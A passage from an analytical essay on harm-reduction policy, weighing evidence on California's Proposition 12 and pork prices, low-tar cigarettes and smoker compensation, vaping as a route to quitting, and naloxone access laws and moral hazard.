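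*Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to January 2026. The table shows its averages for the 18 months before enforcement began and the 25 months after it took full effect. A negative figure means the cut was cheaper in California than elsewhere.

| Product | California price compared with other states, before | After | California's share of US volume, before | After |
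|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loins | −2.0% | +29.8% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Ribs | −5.1% | +16.8% | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Bacon | +7.9% | +24.1% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Shoulders | +0.5% | +16.8% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Ham | −31.8% | −18.0% | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Regulated pork overall | −0.6% | +14.2% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Sausage (exempt) | +8.6% | +8.6% | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Proposition 12 covers whole cuts of pork but exempts sausage, which makes sausage a useful control. The same Californian shops sell both to the same customers, and pay the same rents and wages. If something else in the state, such as a rise in the minimum wage, had made pork more expensive, sausage should have become more expensive too, but its price premium did not change.

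The control is less reliable for the amount people bought. California's share of regulated pork fell by 16 per cent (from 8.5 to 7.1), but its share of sausage also fell, by about 5 per cent. If whatever reduced sausage sales also affected chops and bacon, the law's own effect was nearer 12 per cent. But some shoppers may have replaced expensive chops with sausage, which would have raised sausage sales and hidden part of a wider decline. Some of the pork that Californians stopped buying probably went to other states at a lower price, in which case the number of pigs on American farms fell by less than California's purchases did.

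Most of the extra money shoppers paid did not go to farmers. The retail price gap widened by 72.7 cents a pound in California, while the wholesale premium for compliant pork rose by only 24.2 cents. Lwin and colleagues estimate that shoppers in California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, spent an extra $403.1 million over the 25 months. About 30 per cent of that went to pig farmers and 16 per cent to meat packers. The other 54 per cent was added between the packing plant and the till.

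Among pigs, the law directly benefits only sows, because it sets no minimum space for pigs raised for meat. Lwin and colleagues calculate that at least 11.95 million pigs from compliant farms went to slaughter in those 25 months. If each sow produces about 25 market pigs a year, those pigs came from about 230,000 sows, or around 4 per cent of the American breeding herd. Some of those sows would have had the space anyway, since compliant pork made up 3.4 per cent of wholesale volume before enforcement, compared with an average of 5.3 per cent afterwards.

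Sows got more room and Californians bought less pork, so there is no sign of a rebound here. If purchases are down by 16 per cent, pig farming would have to last 19 per cent longer than it otherwise would to cancel the fall in volume, even before counting any benefit to the sows.

### If people eat chicken instead

That sum leaves out what people ate instead of the pork. Over the 25 months, scanners recorded sales of 485.5 million pounds of regulated pork in California and 6,317 million pounds in the other states. If California had kept its old share of 8.5 per cent, it would have bought about 587 million pounds, roughly 101 million more than it did.

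A standard pig carcass weighs 215 pounds and an American meat chicken yields about 5 pounds, so it takes 43 chickens to replace one pig. The missing pork equals about 471,000 pigs.

| Share of the lost pork that chicken replaces | Fewer pigs | More chickens | Net change in animals raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 471,000 | 0 | −471,000 |
| 2.3% | 471,000 | 471,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 471,000 | 5.1 million | +4.6 million |
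| 100% | 471,000 | 20.3 million | +19.8 million |

So if Californians replaced even a fortieth of the pork with chicken, the law increased the number of animals raised for food. Replacing a whole pig with chickens also increases the total time animals spend on farms. A pig lives for about six months and a meat chicken for less than seven weeks, but the 43 chickens that replace a pig live for about five and a half years in total.

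The table assumes that nobody in other states ate the pork that Californians stopped eating. If they did, fewer pigs were spared and the balance is worse. The table also gives a chicken's suffering the same weight as a pig's. Many people would reject that, but even someone who thought a pig mattered ten times as much would conclude that replacing all of that pork with chicken did more harm than good.

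We don't know how much chicken shoppers bought in place of pork. Tonsor and Olynk saw no shift to other meats after bad publicity, but shoppers may respond differently to high prices than to reports of cruelty. Lwin and colleagues used scanner records to study pork, and chicken sales in the same shops could show how much shoppers switched. The risk is smaller for eggs, because shoppers have no cheap substitute that comes from a smaller animal.

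### Did the industry want reform?

Abolitionists doubt that producers would accept a welfare reform that didn't help them. Their best example is the July 2011 deal between United Egg Producers and the Humane Society of the United States (now Humane World for Animals). The two had fought each other over Proposition 2, but they agreed to ask Congress together for a national law that would replace battery cages with "enriched" cages over about 15 years. Enriched cages have perches and nest boxes and give each hen nearly twice the space. The law would also have required egg cartons to state how the hens lived. In return, the Humane Society dropped its plans for ballot measures in Washington and Oregon.

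The egg producers wanted a single national standard instead of a different one in each state, and the bill would have provided it by overriding state laws. They negotiated only after they had lost in California and faced two more votes. This looks more like limiting losses than seeking respectability, but the bill could still have had the effect that abolitionists fear. If Congress had passed it, enriched cages would have been legal everywhere and California could not have required cage-free eggs in 2018.

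Other farmers stopped the bill. Pork and beef lobby groups opposed it, although it covered only hens, because they thought it would set a precedent for federal rules on their own farms. Some animal groups also opposed it because it would have written cages into national law. Congress left it out of the 2014 farm bill, and the two sides let their agreement lapse. By blocking a mild federal rule for hens, the pork lobby helped make possible a stricter state law that also covered pigs.

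A legal requirement also does less for profits than a voluntary label does, because farmers can charge extra for cage-free eggs only while others still sell ordinary ones. Oh and Vukina (2022), in *The price of cage-free eggs*, modelled the Californian market under Proposition 12 and predicted losses for both buyers and sellers. WATTAgNet's *California's egg producers to take profit hit from Prop 12* reports their predictions that producers' profits would fall by almost 18 per cent and that cage-free eggs would sell for $5.12 a dozen, 65 per cent more than ordinary eggs had cost but 3.4 per cent less than cage-free eggs had.

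Pork producers have mostly fought the laws. The Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign fact sheet, counts 23 court challenges to Proposition 12 and similar laws that the pork council and its allies have lost. The challenges continued after the Supreme Court's ruling. In June 2025 the court refused to hear another from the Iowa Pork Producers Association, according to DTN's *Trump DOJ Targets California Egg Laws* (2025). The meat company Triumph Foods then argued that federal meat inspection law overrides Proposition 12, but a federal court dismissed its case on 2 March 2026, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Rob Bonta et al*.

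The industry has resisted so much that it is hard to believe it welcomes reform, but companies can still adapt after losing. The Center for a Humane Economy notes that Tyson and Seaboard supplied California with compliant pork even though both had supported overturning the law.

California's egg farmers now defend the hen rules they once opposed. The Justice Department sued the state in July 2025, arguing that a federal law on egg inspection overrides those rules. Law360's *United States of America v. The State of California et al* records that egg farmers joined California and animal groups that October in asking the court to dismiss the case. The farmers had paid for new housing, and without the state's rules they would have had to compete with cheaper eggs from caged hens. Daily Intake's *District court rules that DOJ has no standing* (2026) explains that the judge dismissed the suit on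 18 March 2026 because the federal government had not shown that the laws injured it. He did not decide whether federal law overrides California's. Agri-Pulse's *Judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit challenging California layer welfare laws* adds that the decision is a bad sign for a similar federal suit against Michigan.

### The Save Our Bacon Act

After losing in court, the pork council turned to Congress, where earlier attempts to limit such state laws had also failed. Steve King, a Republican congressman from Iowa, had tried to use the 2018 farm bill to stop states from regulating how farms in other states produced the food sold to them. The latest attempt, the Save Our Bacon Act, would have stopped California from applying its ban on selling pork from crated sows to pigs from other states.

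This time the House of Representatives passed a farm bill containing the provision, on 30 April 2026, according to Moynihan (2026) in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*. The Senate's draft left it out. John Boozman, the chairman of the Senate agriculture committee, was still highly optimistic in June that Congress would pass it that year, Miller (2026) reports in *Daybreak Friday, June 26*. His committee approved its version of the bill, without the provision, on 16 September.

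In November the Democrats won both chambers, which left Republicans only a few weeks to finish the bill. On 4 December, SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026) reported that a group of House Republicans had warned their leaders that the provision could wreck the deal. Two days later the leaders of both committees released a negotiated text without the provision. According to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026), congressional leaders hoped to pass the bill by 11 December.

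Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) calls this the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override the state laws through Congress. The group, which campaigned against the provision, says more than 7,200 organisations and individuals opposed federal overrides, including over 5,300 farmers and producers. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri pig farmer who co-founded one of those organisations, told Moynihan that he earns about 5 per cent more for pigs he sells in California and could lose that market without the law.

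Farmers like Maxwell fit the ratchet hypothesis, but it is harder to say how much they mattered. Some members of Congress object on principle to overriding state laws, and the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so a determined minority could have blocked the provision without help from farmers. Hoffmann (2026), in *Ag chairmen address omission of Save Our Bacon*, reports that the negotiated bill requires the Department of Agriculture to study how the state laws affect producers, prices and trade between states. The matter is not closed, since both committee chairmen expect the results to inform future action in Congress.

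### Stricter rules passed, but bans failed

Within California, the sequence looks like a ratchet. A vague rule for farms in the state led to a rule on egg sales, and then to a stricter measure covering eggs, pork and veal. No one has managed to repeal any of them. The stricter measure won 63 per cent of the vote, the same share as the mild one ten years earlier.

Other states fit this pattern less well. Massachusetts had no earlier confinement law, yet in 2016 its voters passed Question 3, which also restricts sales, with 78 per cent of the vote. That was two years before California. Florida was the first state to ban gestation crates, in 2002, but has passed no cage-free egg law since. So a mild law was neither necessary nor sufficient for a strict one. A mild law in one state may instead help strict laws pass in others. Question 3 uses almost the same words as California's Proposition 2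 about animals lying down, standing up and turning around, and campaigners in Massachusetts could also point to a law that had already survived years of lawsuits.

Voters have been much less willing to end a kind of farming than to regulate it.

- **Switzerland, September 2022.** About 63 per cent voted against an initiative to end factory farming. It would have given farmers up to 25 years to meet organic standards and applied the same standards to imports.
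- **Sonoma County, California, November 2024.** About 85 per cent rejected Measure J, which would have phased out large livestock farms within three years.
- **Denver, November 2024.** About 64 per cent rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, which would have closed the city's one remaining plant.

Berkeley did ban factory farms on the same day as the Sonoma vote, but the city had no factory farms. The first victories against slavery and the death penalty followed the same pattern.

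The Swiss vote is the clearest evidence for legitimation. Switzerland had banned battery cages in the early 1990s, before any other country. When the government asked voters to reject the 2022 initiative, one of its main arguments was that Swiss animal protection law was already among the strictest in the world. Earlier reforms had given opponents an argument against abolition. In Sonoma too, organic and small farmers joined the campaign against the ban.

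But the argument may not have changed many votes. The Swiss initiative would have made imported food more expensive, and people in Sonoma feared for local jobs. All three places already had some welfare laws, so we can't tell from these results how people without such laws would have voted. Support was also higher in Switzerland, at 37 per cent, than in Sonoma, at 15 per cent, though the Swiss proposal allowed far more time. Still, the votes count against the hope that two decades of welfare reform had brought the public close to accepting abolition.

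Europe's experience with hens suggests that a reform's design matters. The European Union's ban on battery cages, passed in 1999, still allowed enriched cages, and many farmers bought them. In 2023 about four in ten of the EU's laying hens still lived in enriched cages. Nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition to end cages altogether, but the European Commission missed its end-of-2023 deadline for proposing the law it had promised. High food prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the farmers' protests of 2024 contributed to the delay. The enriched cages also contributed, because they last for decades and a new ban would force their owners to scrap them early.

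Some member states acted without the Commission. Austria banned enriched cages from 2020, and Germany from the end of 2025, with extra time for hardship cases. The American deal of 2011 would have put the same kind of cage into farms across the country and stopped individual states from banning it.

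## Filtered and low-tar cigarettes, and nicotine without smoke

Enriched cages do give hens more room, but a smoker who switched to "light" cigarettes in 1985 usually went on inhaling about as much tar as before. Tar is the sticky residue of smoke that contains many of its cancer-causing chemicals, and from the 1950s cigarette companies steadily lowered the amount measured by testing machines. By 1992 low-tar brands made up 69 per cent of American cigarette sales and received 71 per cent of advertising and promotional spending, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7* (1996).

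Health officials supported the change. Researchers had shown in the 1950s that smokers got lung cancer more often and that tobacco tar gave mice tumours. Most smokers could not or would not quit. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* quotes a 1966 review by the US Public Health Service, which concluded that the less tar and nicotine in the smoke, the less harmful it would be.

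### How the machine measured tar

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, measured tar with a smoking machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until a fixed length of butt remained. The average tar in an American cigarette, measured this way, fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997. These figures come from the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine* (2001), usually known as Monograph 13.

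Companies lowered the machine readings in several ways. Some cigarettes, for example, burned faster, so the machine took fewer puffs. The main innovation was one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Across 32 American brands, air from these holes made up 0 to 83 per cent of each puff.

A smoker can cancel the dilution by taking a bigger puff. If a fraction *d* of the puff is air, the puff has to grow by *d*/(1 − *d*), the same formula as for the break-even growth for a cut in harm.

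| Brand | Air in each puff | Puff that cancels the dilution, starting from 35 ml |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Smokers averaged 43 ml per puff across 32 studies and waited only 34 seconds between puffs, so they drew about twice as much smoke per minute as the testing machine. Someone smoking Marlboro Lights could get as much nicotine as from a regular cigarette with almost no effort.

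Nobody can take a 206 ml puff comfortably, but smokers of the weakest brands could cover the holes with their lips or fingers. In one machine test of a 4.4 mg cigarette, blocking half the holes raised the tar to 7.0 mg and blocking all of them raised it to 12.6 mg. Researchers disagree about how often people did this. University researchers judged from the stains on discarded ultra-light filters that 58 per cent of the smokers had blocked some holes, while industry scientists, who looked for traces of saliva, put the figure for British smokers at 15 per cent. Most smokers didn't know the holes were there. Covering them did not change how much carbon monoxide people took in from Marlboro Lights, so bigger and more frequent puffs probably mattered much more for the popular brands.

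### How much smokers made up

Researchers can estimate how much nicotine a smoker absorbs by measuring cotinine, a substance the body makes from it, in blood or saliva. In one experiment, ten smokers switched for a few days from cigarettes with a machine-measured nicotine yield of 1.0 mg to cigarettes with a yield of 0.4 mg, a drop of 60 per cent. Their cotinine fell by only 25 per cent, so they had made up for 58 per cent of the reduction.

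Smokers get better with practice at making up the lost nicotine. In the larger, longer trials, they made up about 80 per cent of it. Those volunteers had switched because researchers asked them to, and the National Cancer Institute concluded that compensation appears to be complete in people who switch by choice. In a survey of 2,031 English smokers, people whose brands averaged 0.14 mg of nicotine in the official machine tests absorbed about 1.17 mg from each cigarette, while people whose brands averaged 0.91 mg absorbed 1.31 mg. The machine figures differed more than sixfold, but the amounts absorbed differed by only 12 per cent. Since smoke carries tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, people who kept up their nicotine intake also kept up their tar intake.

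This is rebound, but mostly not risk compensation. Smokers drew harder because they were addicted to nicotine, and would have done so even if they had thought the new cigarettes were just as dangerous.

### What happened to disease

If low-tar cigarettes were safer, lung cancer among smokers should have fallen as machine-measured tar fell. The American Cancer Society ran two very large studies more than twenty years apart. Smokers in the second used brands with much less measured tar, but their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers allowed for how many cigarettes people smoked and for how many years.

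Earlier studies had found less lung cancer among smokers of low-tar brands than among other smokers in the same population. Monograph 13 offers two explanations. People who chose low-tar brands were more concerned about their health and may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. Many of the studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides any harm from smoking more after switching. The institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health.

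That may be a little too harsh on the earliest filters. *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a later study in which smokers of low-tar and medium-tar cigarettes had identical risks of lung cancer, but smokers of unfiltered, high-tar cigarettes had a higher risk. The ventilation holes, however, may themselves have done harm. CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes* describes a review of the evidence linking ventilation to adenocarcinoma, now a more common lung cancer in American men than the squamous-cell type. The researchers recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider banning the holes unless someone could show a clear benefit.

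### Did light brands stop people quitting?

Many people switched to light brands for their health. In a 1987 survey, 44 per cent of American smokers said they had at some time changed to a low-tar brand to reduce their risk. In a later survey, 58 per cent of ultra-light smokers and 39 per cent of light smokers gave lower risk as a reason for their choice. It is much harder to establish whether they would otherwise have quit.

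*Unique Features of the 2003 Tobacco Use Supplement* (Tindle, Shiffman and colleagues, 2009) used a government survey of 31,639 people who had been smoking a year earlier. Of these, 39 per cent had switched to a lighter cigarette at some point. The switchers had 51 per cent higher odds of having tried to quit during the year, but 57 per cent lower odds of having succeeded. The published version had similar results, and its researchers told the Los Angeles Times that the reason was unclear (*Light cigarettes may not help smokers quit*, 2009).

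People who switched only to reduce harm had about the same odds of quitting as people who had never switched (an odds ratio of 0.97). The odds were lower for people who had switched for the flavour (0.46) or as a step towards quitting (0.29). Those who switched as a step towards quitting probably included many heavily addicted smokers, since the survey left out anyone who had succeeded in quitting that way before 2002. These results don't fit the simplest legitimation story, because if false reassurance kept people smoking, those who switched only to reduce harm should have had the lowest odds of quitting. But fewer than 1,000 people gave harm reduction as their only reason, so the survey could have missed a modest effect among them.

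Other evidence is weaker still. Matthew Myers (2003), in *Study Finds Smokers of Low-Tar Cigarettes More Motivated to Quit*, discusses a study that followed smokers over time. Those who switched to lower-tar cigarettes wanted to quit more than other smokers did, but were no more likely to try or to succeed. Myers, the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, inferred that light brands had weakened their motivation. Monograph 13 makes the same inference from US Air Force recruits, who had to give up smoking during basic training. A year later, 12.5 per cent of those who had earlier switched brands were still not smoking, compared with 11.1 per cent of the others, even though the switchers had healthier habits and thought themselves less addicted. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that people who were keener to quit would otherwise have quit more often.

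Smoking declined throughout this period, from 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to 23 per cent in 2001. Light cigarettes did not stop the decline, though they may have slowed it.

### What the companies knew and intended

Lawsuits have made public some 33 million pages of tobacco-company documents, which provide unusually good evidence of the companies' intent. At an industry research conference in 1968, S. J. Green described two possible products, a "health-image" cigarette that would reassure smokers and one that would actually cause less disease. Companies had ideas for the second kind, including filters that removed particular poisons and a palladium treatment that reduced carcinogens, but they never sold a product proven to be less toxic. To advertise a cigarette as less deadly, they would have had to admit that their existing ones were deadly.

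In 1975 a Philip Morris researcher reported that people who smoked Marlboro Lights "did not achieve any reduction in smoke intake". Two years later, in an internal document, British American Tobacco raised the question of whether it should "cheat" smokers by designing cigarettes that did well in official tar tables but delivered more when people smoked them. In a 1985 memo, its American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, noted that most smokers compensated and said that "designing to the subconscious is preferred".

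The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a law against organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in *United States v. Philip Morris*. Her *Final Opinion* found that the companies had falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful in order to keep people smoking and protect their revenue. An appeal court had already barred the government from recovering the companies' past profits, so the remedies mostly concerned their public statements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Kessler barred terms such as "mild" and "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, including one about the lack of any significant health benefit from low-tar cigarettes.

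Two weeks later the companies asked for permission to keep using "light" and "low tar" outside the United States. Kessler refused in March 2007, and an appeal court upheld nearly all of her order in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes that the corrections did not run in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018.

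The European Union had already banned such words in 2003. Congress did the same in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009, and the ban took effect in the summer of 2010. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and a year later most American smokers said they could still find their usual brand easily. The law also gave the FDA authority over tobacco for the first time, and its opening findings cite the failure of low-tar cigarettes. As with the British slave regulations, a safety measure that visibly failed helped reformers argue for a stronger law.

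### How a regulator could have known

The FTC's test measured the smoke a machine drew from a cigarette, but people do not smoke like the machine. By 1975, researchers were measuring nicotine in the blood of smokers who changed brands, and in 1983 Benowitz and colleagues reported that smokers of low-yield cigarettes took in no less nicotine than other smokers. If regulators had required blood tests on a few hundred ordinary smokers before allowing the word "light", they would have known this by 1983, 27 years before the American ban on the label.

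Changing the machine's settings would have helped too. When R. J. Reynolds tested a heavily ventilated cigarette with a 50 ml puff every 30 seconds, the nicotine reading rose from 0.11 mg to 0.67 mg. Any product whose reading changes that much when the user behaves a little differently needs a test on people. Making the standard compulsory would not have fixed this. When Europe set a legal maximum for tar, Philip Morris planned to meet it mainly by adding ventilation. A target that a producer can meet without reducing harm is a poor basis for a rule, and AI safety scores that rise with general capability have the same weakness.

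Disease takes decades to appear, so a regulator also has to watch whether the product changes who smokes and who quits. The 2009 Act requires this. A company that wants to advertise a tobacco product as less risky must show that the product, as people actually use it, significantly reduces harm to users and benefits the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco.

### Products without smoke

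Most of the harm from smoking comes from burning tobacco, not from nicotine. Several products now deliver nicotine without burning anything:

- **E-cigarettes, or vapes,** heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine.
- **Heated tobacco** devices warm real tobacco enough to release a vapour but not enough to set it alight.
- **Snus** is moist tobacco that users hold under the lip.
- **Nicotine pouches** work like snus but contain no tobacco leaf.

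These products do much better on the tests that light cigarettes failed. In a large American study by Goniewicz and colleagues (2018), people who only vaped had far less of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their urine than people who smoked. People who did both had no such advantage, so a smoker who adds vaping to smoking may gain nothing.

Randomised trials have also tested whether e-cigarettes help people quit, which nobody ever did for light cigarettes. The latest review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, is *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* (August 2026), which covers 80 studies with 29,861 participants. It estimates that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes succeed for at least six months, compared with 6 who use patches, gum and similar products, and 5 who have counselling alone or no help. Cochrane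 is confident about the comparison with patches and gum, but less so about the comparison with no help, because participants knew which treatment they were getting.

Other reviews agree. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 of them, and HealthDay (2026) reports that all 21 pooled comparisons favoured nicotine e-cigarettes. Even so, at least nine in ten people who try to quit this way fail. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal, in *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026), that the trials don't show that vaping works better than a patch combined with a faster-acting product and counselling. Many who do quit keep using nicotine. Cochrane's earlier summary, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), found that 54 per cent of people who used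 e-cigarettes to stop smoking were still vaping at six months.

National figures look encouraging but are weaker evidence. In the United Kingdom, where health officials have promoted vaping to smokers, the share of adults who smoke fell from 20.2 per cent in 2011 to 10.6 per cent in 2024. By then more people in Great Britain vaped than smoked cigarettes. Yet Australia, which restricts vapes much more tightly, had cut daily smoking to 8.3 per cent by 2022–23, mostly through high taxes and other controls on cigarettes.

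Sweden has the longest experience with smokeless nicotine. It is the only EU country where shops may sell snus, a smokeless tobacco. In a 2023 EU survey, 8 per cent of Swedes smoked, compared with 24 per cent across the Union. Rodu and Phillips (2008) say in *Switching to smokeless tobacco as a smoking cessation method* that smokeless tobacco played a major role in the low smoking rate among Swedish men. But smoking is also rare among Swedish women, and far fewer of them have traditionally used snus, so snus can't be the whole explanation.

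### Teenagers who might never have smoked

The strongest objection to e-cigarettes is that they may draw in people who would not otherwise have used nicotine. In 2019, 27.5 per cent of American high-school students had vaped in the past month, many of whom had never smoked. A 2017 analysis by Soneji and colleagues pooled studies that followed teenagers and young adults over time. About 30 per cent of those who had tried vaping went on to try cigarettes, compared with 8 per cent of those who hadn't.

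Teenagers who try one risky thing are more likely to try another, however, and statistical adjustment can only partly remove that difference. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 15.8 per cent in 2011 to 5.8 per cent in 2019 and 1.7 per cent in 2024, by which time vaping had fallen to 7.8 per cent. If vaping led large numbers of teenagers into smoking, smoking should have risen after vaping became popular. In a 2025 review, Begh and colleagues found the same split between studies of individuals and studies of whole populations, and rated the evidence as very uncertain. Friedman and colleagues found that American states and cities that restricted flavoured e-cigarettes had higher cigarette sales afterwards, which suggests that some people treat the two as substitutes.

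Even if vaping never leads to smoking, it harms teenagers who would otherwise have avoided nicotine. The break-even formula shows how many such teenagers it would take to outweigh the benefit to smokers who switch. In 2015 Public Health England, a government agency, estimated that vaping was around 95 per cent less harmful than smoking. If so, each smoker who switches entirely to vaping offsets the harm to 19 new vapers (0.95/0.05). Critics object that the figure rested largely on the judgement of a small panel. If the true reduction is 80 per cent, each switcher offsets the harm to four new vapers, and if it is 50 per cent, only one. Light cigarettes barely reduced harm, so smokers who switched to them offset almost none of the harm to new smokers.

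### A way out for smokers or for the industry?

Researchers who favour substitution argue, like supporters of clean needles for drug users, that people who can't or won't stop should have something less dangerous. John Britton, an epidemiologist at the University of Nottingham, told the Science Media Centre (2026) that services for quitters should promote vaping as an option. He and others worry that the public now overestimates the danger of vaping, having once underestimated the danger of light cigarettes. The Pharmaceutical Journal cites a 2026 survey in which 54 per cent of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking, a belief that gives smokers no health reason to switch.

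The World Health Organization instead sees a new wave of addiction, and estimated in 2025 that at least 15 million children aged 13 to 15 were vaping. Critics also distrust the companies' motives, with good reason. After studying internal documents, Peeters and Gilmore concluded in 2015 that tobacco companies saw harm reduction as a way to repair their reputation and regain access to scientists and policymakers.

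Philip Morris International has said since 2016 that it wants to replace cigarettes with smoke-free products, and it aims to get more than two-thirds of its revenue from these products by 2030. They brought in nearly 40 per cent in 2024, but the company also shipped about 617 billion cigarettes that year, slightly more than the year before. So far, its new products have been an addition to its cigarette business. They may still have replaced cigarettes among smokers generally, because the company could have kept up its cigarette sales by taking customers from its rivals.

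Governments have mostly restricted the new products without banning them. In 2025 the FDA authorised the sale of Zyn nicotine pouches and Juul e-cigarettes, and the Supreme Court sided with the agency over its refusal to authorise certain flavoured vaping liquids. In January 2026 FDA advisers considered whether Zyn's maker could advertise the pouches as less risky than cigarettes. Cigarette companies had made that kind of claim for "light" brands without seeking approval. Britain banned disposable vapes in June 2025. France went further and banned nicotine pouches by decree from the spring of 2026.

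Britain and New Zealand are among the countries friendliest to vaping, yet legislators in both have voted to phase out cigarette sales, which suggests that safer nicotine does not protect cigarettes from stricter laws. In March 2025 the House of Commons passed a bill to ban tobacco sales permanently to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. New Zealand had passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in February 2024, before the sales ban took effect. Ministers warned of a black market, and the finance minister had said the extra tobacco tax would help pay for tax cuts.

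## Clean needles, naloxone and supervised drug use

Services for people who take illegal drugs mostly try to make taking the drug less deadly, rather than replacing it with a less dangerous product, as vapes and nicotine pouches do for smokers. Needle exchanges hand out sterile syringes and collect used ones, so that people who inject drugs don't spread HIV and hepatitis C by sharing needles. Naloxone is a medicine that blocks the effects of opioids such as heroin and the much stronger fentanyl. A bystander who gives it in time, by injection or nasal spray, can get someone who has overdosed breathing again. At supervised consumption sites, people take drugs they have bought elsewhere while trained staff watch and step in if anyone overdoses.

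Opponents raise the same two objections to all three measures. They think people will take more drugs if drugs are less likely to kill them, and that a government that hands out needles appears to approve of injecting. Paul LePage, then governor of Maine, vetoed a bill to widen access to naloxone partly because he thought it would encourage drug use, according to a research summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Economists call the first objection moral hazard, which here means much the same as risk compensation.

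### Naloxone and moral hazard

From 2010, a growing number of American states let pharmacists supply naloxone to people who had no prescription of their own, so that friends and relatives of drug users could keep it at home. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) used these laws as a natural experiment, since states passed them at different times. It compared changes in cities after a law took effect with changes over the same months in cities that did not yet have one, and adjusted for other opioid laws and the number of police.

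| Outcome | Change after a naloxone law |
|---|---|
| Google searches for "naloxone" | +7% |
| Opioid-related emergency visits | +15% |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | +17% |
| Opioid-related theft | +30% |
| Opioid deaths, on average | no clear change |
| Opioid deaths, Midwest | +14% |

Doleac told CNN (2018) that each use of opioids had become less likely to kill, but people were using them so much more often that just as many died. If so, the increase in use cancelled the whole benefit nationally and outweighed it in the Midwest.

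Emergency visits could have risen even if nobody took more drugs. Suppose that of 100 people who overdose, 80 reach hospital and 20 die at home. If bystanders revive 12 of those 20 and call an ambulance, hospital visits rise from 80 to 92, or 15 per cent. The survivors may also go on taking opioids and stealing to pay for them. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of more people surviving from moral hazard. But if survival explained everything, deaths should have fallen, and the study found no fall. The case for moral hazard therefore depends on the figures for deaths.

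Critics think those figures mostly reflect fentanyl, which spread across the country in the same years and reached some places earlier than others. It could have raised deaths just after a naloxone law passed and hidden the lives the law saved. Doleac and Mukherjee checked that deaths from suicide, heart disease and car crashes did not also rise after the laws passed, but that check can't detect a change in the drug supply. The Conversation's *Naloxone remains controversial to some, but here's why it shouldn't be* points out that data on fentanyl were too unreliable for the study to control for it. The article adds that naloxone was still scarce in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where overdose deaths kept rising. Ohio is in the Midwest, the region where the study found that the laws backfired.

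The laws may also have done very little to get naloxone to people. Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, made this objection in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), and later research supports her. *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) found that laws passed between 2010 and 2015 increased pharmacy supply by only 1.41 prescriptions per 100,000 residents each quarter, or about 70 in a state of five million people. Community groups also gave out naloxone, and Baltimore's programme went from 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland changed its law. But that change came only in October 2015, near the end of the period Doleac and Mukherjee studied.

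The big increase in naloxone supply came in 2016 with Narcan, a nasal spray that anyone can use without training. In states that already let pharmacists supply naloxone freely, the spray's arrival added 9.20 prescriptions per 100,000 residents each quarter. Strong moral hazard should have made deaths jump, but deaths from heroin and prescription opioids fell by about 0.14 per 100,000 each quarter in those states, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In states that passed their laws after the spray arrived, deaths fell by 0.64, a much clearer result.

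Peet and colleagues found no change in deaths from fentanyl, perhaps because a single dose of naloxone is often too weak to reverse a fentanyl overdose. The lack of change limits naloxone's benefit, but it is also evidence against Doleac and Mukherjee's suggestion that naloxone encouraged people to switch to fentanyl.

Other studies of the laws have conflicting results. Rees and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found that opioid deaths fell by 9 to 11 per cent after a naloxone law, but their data stop in 2014, before most states had one. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found more deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine after naloxone laws and some other opioid policies. Naloxone does nothing for a cocaine overdose, so the rise in cocaine deaths seems more likely to come from fentanyl in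 the cocaine supply than from users feeling safer.

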